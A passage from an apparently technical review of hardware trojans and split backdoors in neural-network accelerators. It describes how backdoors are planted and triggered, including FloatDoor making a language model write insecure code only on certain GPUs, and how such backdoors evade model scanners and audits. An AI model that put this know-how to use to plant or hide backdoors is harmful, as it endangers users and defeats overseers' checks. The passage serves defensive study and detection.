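For the hardware test, the team chose the larger mark and the penalty on total size. Seven changes had been enough before quantization, but it took 30 on the DPU to reach the 78.15% success rate reported earlier. The rate leveled off at about 83% after about 40 changes and did not rise further with up to 100. Clean accuracy stayed at around 94%, the same as for the quantized model without a backdoor.

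The paper describes the 30 changes as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage fits the roughly 44,000 parameters in the last layer, where all the changes are. VGG-16 has about 14.7 million weights in its convolutional layers alone, and 30 is about 0.0002% of those. The distinction hardly affects the attack, but it matters to anyone who plans to find altered weights by sampling.

The trojan replaces data in 16-byte lines, so changing 30 weights takes at most 480 bytes of replacement data. The circuit made the DPU 0.24% larger. It added no clock cycles, because it swaps the data while the data is already moving into the buffer. These results are for a DPU with one core and one data port, which the researchers chose so that they would not have to synchronize several streams. A version for parallel ports would need more logic.

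### Getting the configuration to the chip

The attack depends on loading the replacements after the chip is in use. To do this, the attacker needs a copy of the model, the layout of its weights in memory and a way to write to the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues worked out the layout by compiling their own models and tracing known values through the system.

They suggest delivering the replacement weights through an over-the-air update, a visit to a workshop, a break-in or an accomplice at the company that installs the model, but they didn't test any of these. They put the weights in their FPGA's bitstream and reloaded it, and they say they left out a dedicated update mechanism. *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, quotes co-author Konrad Rieck as saying that they had developed a mechanism for configuring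 the backdoor from outside. The experiment supports this claim only for an FPGA.

That limits what the experiment proves. Someone who can load a new bitstream onto an FPGA doesn't need a dormant trojan, since the same file could contain the complete one. The paper acknowledges that attackers could insert a trojan this way. The dormant design is useful mainly on custom chips, whose circuits can't change after manufacture. There the attacker would need an additional way to load the trojan's data, which the paper calls a "programming interface" but doesn't build. The paper argues that the attack would carry over to chips such as Google's TPU because their architecture resembles the DPU's. A similar architecture could accommodate the trojan, but the attacker would still need a way to load the data.

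The interface, which the 0.24% figure excludes, would also add to the overhead, and so would the storage. On the FPGA, the bitstream fills the trojan's memory each time the chip starts. A custom chip would instead need memory that the attacker can write to, and ordinary on-chip memory loses its contents when the power is off. The attacker would have to add permanent storage to the chip or leave software on the machine to reload the replacements after every restart. An investigator could look for that software, and for registers that accept data but aren't in the chip's documentation.

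### Other ways to corrupt the data

Later trojans also change only a few weights. The trojan in *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2026) alters the few that matter most to the network's performance. It is meant to cause general damage, so it doesn't need a mark on the input.

A payload can also change the order of the values without changing the values themselves. In a small calculation in *SoWaF* (2021), shuffling blocks of weights in one convolutional layer changed 72% of the layer's outputs by more than 95%. A check that adds up the weights as they arrive would miss this, because the total stays the same. To detect the shuffle, a check has to depend on each weight's position as well as its value.

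A trojan could also target a language model's key-value cache, the part of memory that stores intermediate results for all the earlier text. The model reads these results again for each new word fragment it produces. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists this cache among an attacker's possible targets, along with the weights and the chip's control code. The attack in *CacheTrap* (2025) uses Rowhammer to flip one chosen bit in the cache of a Llama model. A trojan on the memory path could make the same change without Rowhammer if it could identify the address that held the value. The altered entry could then affect the rest of the answer, since the model keeps rereading it.

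### What the payloads would leave behind

Zeroed activations would produce a run of wrong answers after one odd-looking picture, and memory would contain zeros where the arithmetic circuits had calculated other values. Comparing the chip's outputs with those of the same quantized model in software, as described earlier, could reveal the weight-swapping trojan. The swap happens on every run, so the logits should often shift slightly even on pictures without the mark, while the answer stays the same. A tester should therefore compare logits as well as labels, and repeat the comparison after the chip enters service, because a trojan that has not yet been configured changes neither.

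## Trojans in multiply-accumulate arrays and activation units

A trojan in the arithmetic circuits acts on numbers after they leave memory, so it can change a product, a running sum or an activation while every stored weight stays correct. But it has access to less information than a trojan in the memory controller, because a multiply-accumulate unit receives only a weight, an activation and a running sum, and no addresses.

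### One unit, many neurons

In a systolic array, a fixed rule determines which unit handles which weight. In the 256-by-256 grid that Zhang and colleagues simulated, a weight's column is the remainder after dividing its neuron's number by 256, and its row is the remainder after dividing its input's number by 256. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, column 7 therefore computes neurons 7, 263, 519 and so on up to 1,799. The same rule applies to every layer.

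Convolutional layers share units even more heavily. Such a layer reads and writes a stack of two-dimensional maps called channels. The rule assigns each weight to a unit based only on the pair of channels the weight connects, so all nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter between two channels pass through the same unit.

A crude payload, such as a wire that always carries a 1, affects all of these calculations. The damage again depends on which bit is changed. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse* (2024) tested stuck bits in the links between units and found that errors in a number's exponent did the most harm. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain why only four faulty units caused a large loss of accuracy. The faults often changed the high-order bits, which made the last layer's activations far too large.

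A precise payload has to act at the right moment. The speech network in that study needs 64 tiles for each of its first three layers and eight for the last, or 200 in all. A tile takes 2 × 256 + *B* clock ticks for a batch of *B* inputs. With 256 inputs, the whole network takes:

200 × (512 + 256) = 153,600 ticks

A given unit works on a particular third-layer neuron for a particular input in only eight of those ticks. To alter only that neuron, the trojan would have to count tiles and inputs. Software sets the batch size and the order of the tiles, and a change in either would make the trojan alter the wrong neuron.

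### Choosing which neurons to alter

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018), an early demonstration of the idea, avoided the scheduling problem by assuming a chip built around one trained network, possibly with the weights wired in. The attacker works somewhere in the supply chain and can read the network's structure and weights from the design, but has no training or test data. The attacker's goal is to make the chip misclassify one chosen picture.

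The attacker first runs the network in software on that picture and records the activations in the layer to be attacked. Next, the attacker calculates how strongly each neuron in the layer influences each output. If any wrong answer will do, the ranking is:

score = β₁ × (how much the neuron lowers the current answer) + β₂ × (how much it raises the others)

The attacker chooses β₁ and β₂ to set the balance between the two aims. The method then increases the activation of the highest-ranked neuron and repeats the calculation until the answer changes. The trojan must detect the values the picture produces inside the network and make the same changes in hardware.

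The main test used a seven-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table shows approximate numbers of neurons, calculated from the reported percentages, for trigger images that resemble ordinary digits.

| Layer | Neurons | Altered to get any wrong answer | Altered to get a chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 (0.17%) | 28 (0.18%) |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 (0.08%) | 19 (0.06%) |
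| 3 | 11,760 | 5 (0.04%) | 16 (0.14%) |
| 4 | 15,680 | 20 (0.13%) | 14 (0.09%) |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 (0.03%) | 23 (0.39%) |
| 6 | 150 | 1 (0.67%) | 3 (1.83%) |
| 7 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (22.17%) |

The paper's best-known figure is the 0.03% of neurons changed in the fifth layer, about two neurons on average. The abstract gives this figure for attacks that force a specified answer, but the results table lists it under attacks that aim for any wrong answer. Forcing a specified answer required changing about 23 neurons. A network for color photographs was harder to attack, and attacks on its second layer changed more than 200 neurons.

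The number of neurons needed also depends on the activation function. With random pictures as triggers, forcing a chosen answer through the fifth layer took about five neurons when the network used ReLU, which has no upper limit, and about 89 when it used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

The altered networks gave exactly the same answers as the originals on the test data. The trojan responds to one picture, which the researchers had removed from the test set, so this result is less impressive. They ran everything in TensorFlow, a software library, and sketched the circuits only as block diagrams. A single neuron in the fifth layer has 720 inputs, and they don't report how many of these the trigger would have to check, so the circuit needed to alter two neurons may not be small.

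Later designs, including those of Amgain and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues, moved toward the output, where fewer neurons need to change.

### A locking key that harms one class

An attacker may also be able to use logic locking, circuitry that designers add to stop a factory from making and selling extra chips. The designers make part of the circuit depend on a secret key, which they withhold from the factory. With a wrong key, that part gives wrong results for certain inputs. Many locking schemes keep such inputs rare, because frequent errors would help an attacker's software work out the key. In two well-known schemes, a wrong key of *k* bits corrupts only one input in 2ᵏ.

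*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a dishonest factory that makes extra chips and deliberately gives them a wrong key. In the paper's tests, the lock is in one neuron's activation function and adds a large error when the activation falls within a narrow range determined by the key. If the neuron reaches that range mainly on images of one class, the chip misclassifies that class and handles most others normally.

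The factory finds a suitable key by keeping the network's weights fixed and training only the key. It needs a legitimate chip with its test connections enabled, so that it can observe individual neurons, but it doesn't need to know the weights. The finished chip has no added circuitry, so comparing its layout with the design would reveal nothing.

The researchers simulated the attack in PyTorch on three image classifiers, locking one randomly chosen neuron in each and using two target classes. One classifier is an MLP, a small network of fully connected layers that classifies digits. The other two are convolutional networks that classify color photographs.

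| Network | Target class | Change in its accuracy (points) | Largest loss in another class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 1 | −37.4 | −22.0 |
| MLP | 6 | −41.9 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −7.5 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −5.9 |

The results vary widely between classes and networks. In the MLP, the key aimed at class 1 also severely reduced accuracy on class 9, while the key aimed at class 6 raised class 9's accuracy by 14.3 points. The main result, a 74-point loss in the target class and an average loss of 1.7 points elsewhere, applies only to ResNeXt29. With so few neurons and classes tested, it is hard to tell whether larger networks are more vulnerable or the chosen neurons happened to suit the attack.

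The method is also poor at forcing a particular wrong answer. In four attempts on ResNet18, the chance of getting the attacker's chosen answer rose by an average of only 1.15 percentage points, and in one attempt it fell slightly. Xu and colleagues explain that the key controls when the error occurs but not how large it is.

They also tested sharing one locked unit among several neurons. ResNeXt29 gave the same result with one, three or five neurons sharing the unit, but in smaller networks the errors spread to more of the other classes. Five is still few compared with the number sharing a column in a TPU-like grid, where each column computes eight neurons in a single 2,000-neuron layer and then moves on to the next layer.

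A buyer would probably notice this attack. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, the attack on ResNeXt29 would lower overall accuracy by about nine points, and checking accuracy by class would make the problem even more obvious. The paper acknowledges that the trigger isn't very stealthy and suggests targeting features that appear in fewer images.

### Which circuits do the most damage

Xu and colleagues locked neurons at random. In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) compared types of circuit by altering one processing unit at a time. They designed their own accelerators for three small networks that recognize traffic signs. Most layers had 16 units, with four assigned to the center of the picture and 12 to the edges.

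| Altered unit | Payload | Pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4–9% |
| Convolution, normalization or fully connected | Switches a multiplier to lower precision | 4–14% |
| Max pooling, edges of picture | Passes on the smallest value instead of the largest | 8–12% |
| Max pooling, center of picture | Passes on the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% |
| ReLU6 | Lets activations leave their normal range of 0 to 6 | 68–91% |
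| Classification | Selects the lowest score instead of the highest | 100% |

Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value from each small area. Each accelerator has a single classification unit, which chooses the final answer, so reversing its comparison makes every answer wrong. Each ReLU6 unit in this design serves only its own layer, yet altering one made most answers wrong. In a chip where one activation unit serves every layer, the errors could spread further.

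Sun and colleagues conclude that convolutional and fully connected layers are robust to this kind of trojan, but the payload they used there was much milder than the others. It made multiplication less precise, so the results were still roughly right. Zhang and colleagues' stuck bits affected the same kind of arithmetic and did far more harm. The type of change can matter as much as its location. In *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, setting a few important weights to zero reduced accuracy by 26.7% on average, while reversing their signs reduced it by 48.1%.

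Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests in MATLAB, after checking that its results matched a circuit simulation. They didn't run the trojans on a manufactured chip. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes an attack on systolic arrays that reorders the inputs to adders inside the multipliers, which makes the chip age faster but leaves the results correct.

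### Spiking networks

A precise trojan is easier to build if the data is tagged with its source. A spiking neural network passes information as brief pulses called spikes. Each neuron adds up the spikes it receives and sends its own when the total reaches a threshold. Many spiking chips transmit a spike as the address of the neuron that fired, so a circuit that handles many neurons can still pick out one of them.

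*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan that uses these addresses to monitor a single neuron. When the neuron produces a chosen sequence of spikes, the payload makes it fire continuously, even after the input stops. The extra spikes spread through the later layers and distort every output that follows.

The attacker in this scenario supplies the accelerator, trains the customer's model and controls the compiler. The attacker builds the trojan into one hardware neuron before the model exists. After training the model, the attacker simulates each of its neurons firing continuously to find the one that does the most damage, and has the compiler assign that neuron to the altered hardware. Finally, the attacker calculates an input that makes the neuron produce the trigger sequence. In one test, this calculation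 took about two minutes.

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which neuron the attacker chooses. In a simulated digit classifier with 98.19% accuracy, attacking the worst neuron in the second layer lowered accuracy by only 0.61 points, while attacking the worst in the fourth lowered it by 89.29. A gesture classifier with 86.36% accuracy lost 69.32 or 77.27 points, depending on which of two hidden layers the attacker used. A speech classifier with 76.59% accuracy lost at least 66.43 points.

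The team also ran the trojan on an FPGA with a small network that recognizes the four suits of playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25% because the chip classified every input as hearts. The trojan added 62 lookup tables (0.138%) to a design of 44,704 and increased power use by about one milliwatt.

The evidence on accidental triggers is weaker. In the gesture test, the trigger sequence covered ten time steps and didn't appear in any of 1,341 recordings. By the statistical rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one accidental trigger in about 450 recordings, or one every 11 minutes at 1.45 seconds per recording. A single accidental trigger would be enough to expose the trojan, because the neuron keeps firing afterward.

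### Analog accelerators

Some experimental accelerators do their arithmetic inside the memory itself. Each memory cell stores a weight as its electrical conductance, *G*, and the chip applies each input as a voltage, *V*. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire:

current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

This total is the neuron's weighted sum, and a converter at the end of the wire turns it into a digital number. Converters are large, so several neurons share each one.

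*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a trojan that steals weights by silencing all but one of these converters. A picture with a hidden code in its pixels activates the trojan, which diverts current away from the other converters. The attacker then sends a picture that drives a single memory cell. The remaining converter switches at a rate that depends on the cell's current, and this rate affects the chip's power consumption. The attacker can estimate the cell's weight by comparing the measured power with a library of reference traces.

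The attacker needs physical access, an oscilloscope and knowledge of the network's structure. The test digit-recognition network had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, so the attacker would have to measure 41,000 weights one by one.

Wu and colleagues report recovering more than 90% of the weights with each type of memory they simulated, but the share depends on the converter's resolution. With one memory type, it rose from 64.1% to 97.1% when they added two bits. With 5-bit converters, the accuracy of even an incomplete copy differed from the original's by less than 2.65 points. The trojan's area stayed below 0.5%.

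Accidental activation could expose the trojan, however. With a code of 50 to 75 bits, one trojan was triggered by about one in 1,000 random test patterns. If ordinary images triggered it equally often, a chip processing 30 images a second would activate it by accident about every 33 seconds. Each appearance of the code switches the trojan on or off, so the fault would last until the code appeared again.

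These results come from transistor-level simulations of a 65-nanometer process, with added noise and manufacturing variation. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of analog and spiking hardware, concludes that evidence for trojans in such chips still comes mostly from simulations and isolated prototypes. It also describes tampering with magnetic memory during manufacture, without adding a circuit, by slightly changing the thickness of an insulating layer. In simulation, this made a network misread certain digits but left most others unaffected.

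### Signs of an altered unit

An active payload in one column of a 256-column grid would tend to produce errors in neurons 256 places apart. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) locates faulty weight registers by feeding in known numbers that have no common factors, so the size of the output error indicates the row. This method would work on a trojan only while its payload was active. On a spiking chip, an investigator could look for a neuron that fires without input, and on an analog chip, for a converter that outputs nothing while its column carries current.

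## Backdoors split between the model and the chip

In an ordinary model backdoor, the weights both detect the attacker's trigger and change the answer when it appears, so a scan of the model can look for either function. A split backdoor puts part of this mechanism in the model and the rest in the chip. The model gives correct answers on an unaltered chip, and the altered chip runs other models normally. Warnecke et al. and Ahmed et al. instead put the whole attack in the accelerator and left the model file unchanged.

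### A hidden network inside the network

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes an early split attack. The attacker supplies the accelerator and the software that prepares the customer's network for it, and can interfere with training, but cannot control the customer's input images. The full network behaves normally. When the trojan is active, the chip ignores nearly half or most of the weights in each convolutional layer, and the remaining weights form a smaller network that gives the attacker's answers.

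The choice of weights depends on how the chip adds up its products. If it processes a whole 3-by-3 filter at once, the hidden network uses the five weights that form a cross in the middle. If it processes eight input channels at once, the hidden network uses the first two channels of every eight. The attacker trains the two parts in turn:

1. Set all weights outside the hidden network to zero.
2. Train the remaining weights on falsified data, for example with two labels swapped.
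3. Freeze those weights, bring back the others, and train only the others on correct data until the full network is accurate again.

Suppose the hidden weights add 3 to a neuron's running sum and the other weights add −2, so the neuron normally receives 1. When the trojan replaces the other products with zeros, the neuron receives 3. On an FPGA, this payload needed only a wire and an OR gate because the processing elements already had a reset signal that the trojan could use.

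Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of color photographs, and had the hidden network swap the labels for airplanes and automobiles. Accuracy was 91.78% with the trojan off, compared with 91.79% for the original. Turning the trojan on made the chip swap the labels on 92.6% of the pictures in those two classes. The channel-based version swapped 70.4%.

They also tried to get a stranger past a face-recognition system, but this backdoor was less well hidden in the model. The hidden network learned to identify a man who was not in the normal training data as somebody else. It did so 78.9% of the time with the cross-shaped filters and 70% with the channels. But with the trojan off, the full network made the same mistake 12.2% and 44.4% of the time, so a tester who tried the man's picture on the model alone could have noticed. All four percentages fit a test of 90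 pictures, the number left after the researchers used ten of the man's hundred for training, so the result seems to rest on one man's face.

Amgain and colleagues object that the attacker would need physical access to switch the trojan on through a wire. Li and colleagues mention the wire only as the simplest trigger, and a counter or a rare sequence of events could trigger the trojan without physical access. A more serious weakness is that anyone who suspects the attack can imitate it in software by setting the same weights to zero. Only a few ways of dividing the weights suit a given chip's adders, so a tester could try them all.

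### A neuron that signals the mark

HAMLOCK puts less of the backdoor in the model. Amgain and colleagues released it in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in August 2026. At most three neurons react strongly to the attacker's mark, and this barely affects the model's answer. One circuit on the chip monitors those neurons, and another changes the logits.

The attacker is the manufacturer that puts the model on an edge device. The customer may have downloaded an altered model from a public website, or may hand over a clean one that the manufacturer then alters. If the manufacturer alters the model, any scan the customer ran before handing it over checked only the original weights.

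The simplest version uses one neuron in the first layer, which takes the pixels directly as input. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero everywhere except where the mark will be, so the rest of the picture doesn't affect it. The attacker then either designs a mark to suit the remaining weights or changes the signs of those weights to suit a given mark, and adjusts the bias so that ordinary pictures leave the neuron's total below zero.

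Suppose the mark covers three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights there are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. The strongest mark is bright where the weight is positive and dark where it is negative, so its pixels are 1, 0 and 1. With a bias of −0.7, the totals are:

marked picture: (0.5 × 1) + (−0.2 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) − 0.7 = 0.1

ordinary picture: (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.7) − 0.7 = −0.29

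The circuit can tell these totals apart from the sign bit alone. It has to read that bit before ReLU, which removes negative values.

Pruning, a common cleanup step that deletes inactive neurons, may remove a neuron that stays at zero on every ordinary picture. To avoid this, the attacker can let the neuron respond a little to ordinary pictures and set the threshold higher. The circuit then checks the activation's rough size by comparing only its eight exponent bits with a preset value, which is enough to tell whether the activation has reached 8 or 16, for example.

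Amgain and colleagues concede that a defender who inspects individual neurons in the first layer might find the altered one. Their other version therefore uses one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. For each layer, the attacker looks for neurons that the network can do without, using 100 sample pictures, and picks the one that responds most differently when the mark is present. Its weights then change as follows:

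new weight = |old weight| × sign(average input with the mark − average input without it)

After this change, every difference the mark makes to the neuron's inputs tends to raise the neuron's total. One such neuron may also respond to some unmarked pictures, so the circuit activates the payload only when all three neurons exceed their thresholds.

The payload raises the exponent of the chosen class's logit. In the road-sign example, "stop" had a logit of 5 and "speed limit" had 4. Adding 1 to the exponent of the 4 doubles it to 8, so the classifier chooses "speed limit". The published circuit code, which is simplified, only raises the exponent, and this would make a negative logit more negative. Classifiers often give unlikely classes negative logits, so the success rates below probably come from a simulated payload that added a large positive number.

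### HAMLOCK's results

The team used a 3-by-3-pixel mark on four image datasets: MNIST (digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two losses in the one-neuron column are for the version that designs the mark and the version that changes the weights' signs.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy lost, one neuron (points) | Success, one neuron | Accuracy lost, three neurons (points) | Success, three neurons |
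|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.1 / 0.4 | 100% | 0.0 | 100% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 100% | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 100% | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.2 / 1.7 | 100% | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.3 / 1.1 | 100% | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 100% | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.9 / 2.6 | 100% | 0.8 | 97.0% |

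Without the altered hardware, marked pictures got the attacker's label at most 0.6% of the time. The 100% the team reports for MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 is for the one-neuron version, which is also easier to find in the weights.

Clean accuracy drops only slightly except on ImageNet, where the 2.6-point loss would mean about 1,300 more errors on the usual 50,000-image test set. Customers who trained the model themselves would know its original accuracy and could notice the drop, but they might blame quantization.

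### What the model scans missed

The team ran six detectors on HAMLOCK and, for comparison, on DFBA, an ordinary model backdoor. For four of the detectors, they report the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen marked picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Detector | What it examines | DFBA | HAMLOCK |
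|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Whether a small pattern forces one label | Missed | Missed |
| MNTD | Whether the model resembles known tampered models | Missed | Missed |
| IBD-PSC | Whether answers persist when weights are scaled up | 0.98–1.00 | 0.47–0.50 |
| TED | How a picture's activations develop through the layers | 0.89–0.99 | 0.47–0.51 |
| STRIP | Inputs and outputs only | 0.48–0.63 | 0.45–0.60 |
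| BBCaL | Inputs and outputs only | 0.40–0.50 | 0.37–0.60 |

Of the six defenses, only IBD-PSC and TED could reliably detect DFBA, the ordinary backdoor, so only their results show that splitting the attack made it harder to find. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that causes a wrong answer, but under HAMLOCK no such pattern exists on sound hardware. The team also tested STRIP and BBCaL with the payload active, and neither did better.

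Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of data) and pruning didn't remove the backdoor either. The one-neuron version still succeeded 100% of the time after each, and the three-neuron version mostly stayed above 90%. In one test, the defender even had marked pictures from the attack itself. The model already classified them correctly, so there were no errors for training to correct by changing the signal neuron. For the pruning test, the researchers adjusted the one-neuron attack to keep its neuron active on ordinary pictures, which weakens their claim that HAMLOCK gets past model-level defenses without any adaptation.

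### Is the circuit undetectable?

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware trojan undetectable in their abstract, although they ran no hardware tests. They cite its small overhead and point out that a tester could not try enough inputs to set it off by chance.

The circuit is small, taking up 71 square micrometers in the one-neuron version and 100 in the three-neuron version, or a few dozen simple gates. Both power overheads mentioned earlier are for the three-neuron version, 0.01% on the ResNet-18 accelerator and 3.4% on the VGG-16 accelerator, which is about a thirtieth of the size.

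Their argument about inputs assumes that the tester searches blindly. A tester who has the altered model can do better by working out the mark from the altered neuron. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels. The tester could calculate the pattern that excites each filter most, paste it into a picture, and compare the chip's answer with the software's. A 3-by-3 pattern fits into a 32-by-32 picture in 900 positions, so trying every filter in every position would take 64 × 900 = 57,600 pictures. A chip that processes 1,000 pictures a second would finish in about a minute. Nobody has reported running this test, and it would be much less effective against the three-neuron version, whose trigger depends on neurons deeper in the network. It would also fail if the manufacturer had altered the weights and the customer had only the original model.

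Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's designers, has since told Help Net Security, in *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, that an effective defense could combine searching the finished silicon for malicious circuits with monitoring the model's internal behavior in use. Both methods have limits, which later sections cover, but his answer doesn't fit well with calling the attack "undetectable". He also expects activation monitoring to work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips, and says his group is working on this.

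Because the team left commercial GPUs out of its threat model, HAMLOCK is weak evidence about datacenter GPUs in either direction.

### Genuine chips as the other half

An attacker may not need to alter the chip. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, trained a backdoor that responds to a disturbance inside the network instead of a mark on the picture. They caused the disturbance by aiming electromagnetic pulses at a genuine ARM microcontroller. Defenses that search the input for a trigger miss this one, but the attacker has to be close to the device.

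Ordinary rounding can also serve as a trigger, and an attacker can exploit it remotely. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on how the terms are grouped. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different GPUs group their additions differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix calculation whose exact result is 1. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

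Such differences almost never change a model's answer. Möller and colleagues, who released their work in January 2026, altered models so that a difference of this kind changes the answer on one chosen picture. The attack alternates between two steps:

1. Train the model on one GPU until the picture's two highest logits are almost equal. Penalties keep the correct label on top and the weights close to their original values.
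2. Make 256 slightly different copies of the model and run them on both GPUs, looking for one that gives different answers. Half the copies rearrange the weights so that the mathematics is the same but the order of addition changes. The other half have five flipped bits.

If no copy works, the attacker repeats the process, up to six times in the experiments. On one vision transformer, the logit-gap step alone succeeded in 56% of attempts. Using both kinds of altered copies raised the rate to 96%.

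The team tested three ImageNet classifiers on an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and a partitioned A100. With 32-bit numbers, at least 94% of attempts succeeded on average for every network and GPU, apart from one pairing. The whole and the partitioned A100 produced identical numbers on ResNet-18, so the attacker had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Attempts to make the wrong answer appear on only one of the GPUs succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

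This backdoor is much narrower than HAMLOCK because the attacker must choose a particular picture in advance, rather than a mark that works on any picture. That picture must also arrive almost unchanged. The backdoors still worked when the input changed by up to about 1,000 times the smallest step in a 32-bit number, but a change of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph is dozens of times larger than that. A new photograph of the same scene would probably not trigger the backdoor. The attack also could not reliably handle more than four pictures at once.

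### From one picture to any prompt

In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a chosen input and applied the idea to language models. They first measured how rounding differs across 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and several makes of processor. The average difference in activations distinguished every pair of platforms except two pairs of server processors.

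The attack leaves the model's early layers unchanged, since these produce the small differences between platforms. Weights added to the middle layers enlarge the difference until it clearly identifies the platform, and others added to the later layers use this signal to change the output. The attacker then merges the added weights into the model without changing its structure. The attacker needs access to the target platform only while preparing the attack.

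To test the signal, the team made the model Qwen3-4B begin its answers with an invisible character that depended on the platform. It chose the right character 92% of the time when distinguishing an H100 from an H200, two chips of the same generation, and at least 95% of the time in the other four tests. The team then trained the larger Qwen3-8B to write insecure code on an A100 and secure code on an H200. On a set of difficult programming tasks, its code was vulnerable 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% of the time on the H200. Before this training, the rate was 11.8%.

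The backdoor was easy to destroy. Deleting the smallest 10% of the weights, or running the model with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, cut the success rate of the invisible-character version from 100% to below 1% and hardly affected the model's general ability. Loose and colleagues didn't test a backdoor designed to survive these measures. Even so, FloatDoor is a more serious concern for datacenter GPUs than HAMLOCK, because it worked on unmodified datacenter chips and the attacker only has to replace or supply the model.

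### Scanning on one machine, serving on another

Möller and colleagues treat a model as a family of slightly different functions, one for each kind of hardware. An auditor scans the function computed on the auditor's machine, but users get answers from the function computed on the server. If neither the chips nor the model has been tampered with, the difference is usually negligible. FloatDoor makes it large enough to change the text the model generates, and a hardware trojan can make it as large as the attacker wants.

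Scanners struggle even when the model contains the whole backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred language models with hidden triggers and assumed the defender knew what harmful behavior to look for. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, while two others never did. Such searches can identify a trigger only if it produces the harmful behavior during testing. With a split backdoor, the right phrase produces an ordinary answer on the auditor's machine, so the search misses it.

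Scanning on the serving hardware is therefore a sensible precaution, but its value depends on the attack. FloatDoor produces insecure code in response to ordinary requests, so a standard code-security test on the A100 would reveal it. A scan would miss the HAMLOCK and Möller backdoors unless it included the mark or exact picture that triggers them.

The scan should also use the same software, number format and batch size (the number of inputs the chip processes together) as the live service. When Möller and colleagues changed the batch size, some of their backdoors still worked nearly every time and others almost never did. An auditor with the right GPU could therefore still miss a backdoor if the settings were wrong. Comparing outputs across machines can expose a difference that testing one machine would not, though the comparison has to allow for normal rounding.

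Changing the model after the scan also helps but has similar limits. One step of fine-tuning on clean data left at most 6% of Möller's backdoors working, whereas HAMLOCK survived much more retraining. The owner should also check that the weights on the device match the ones they scanned. This may be difficult on a finished edge chip, where Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to read the weights back.

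### Signs of a split backdoor

On a chip with HAMLOCK, every layer's activations would be correct, but one logit would be higher than those activations should produce. A chip with Hu-Fu would give the same answers as a software copy of the network with a regular pattern of weights set to zero. A model with FloatDoor would show unusually large differences between genuine machines. In tests on two platforms, activations in the fourteenth layer normally differed by less than 0.1, but after the attack they differed by roughly 70 to 120. A model with one of Möller's backdoors would produce two nearly equal logits for the chosen picture on any GPU.

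## Trojans that leak weights and activations

A trojan that steals weights or activations can leave every answer correct, so comparing the chip's answers with those of a software copy would not reveal it. The trojan must both read the data and get it to the attacker, which are separate problems.

Reading weights and activations is often easier for a trojan than sending them out of the chip. A trojan in the memory controller only has to copy data that the circuit already handles, but an accelerator normally returns its results to a host processor and has no outside connection of its own. Perez and Pagliarini's trojan and Wu and colleagues' analog trojan sent data out through the chip's power consumption.

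### A leak hidden in Wi-Fi traffic

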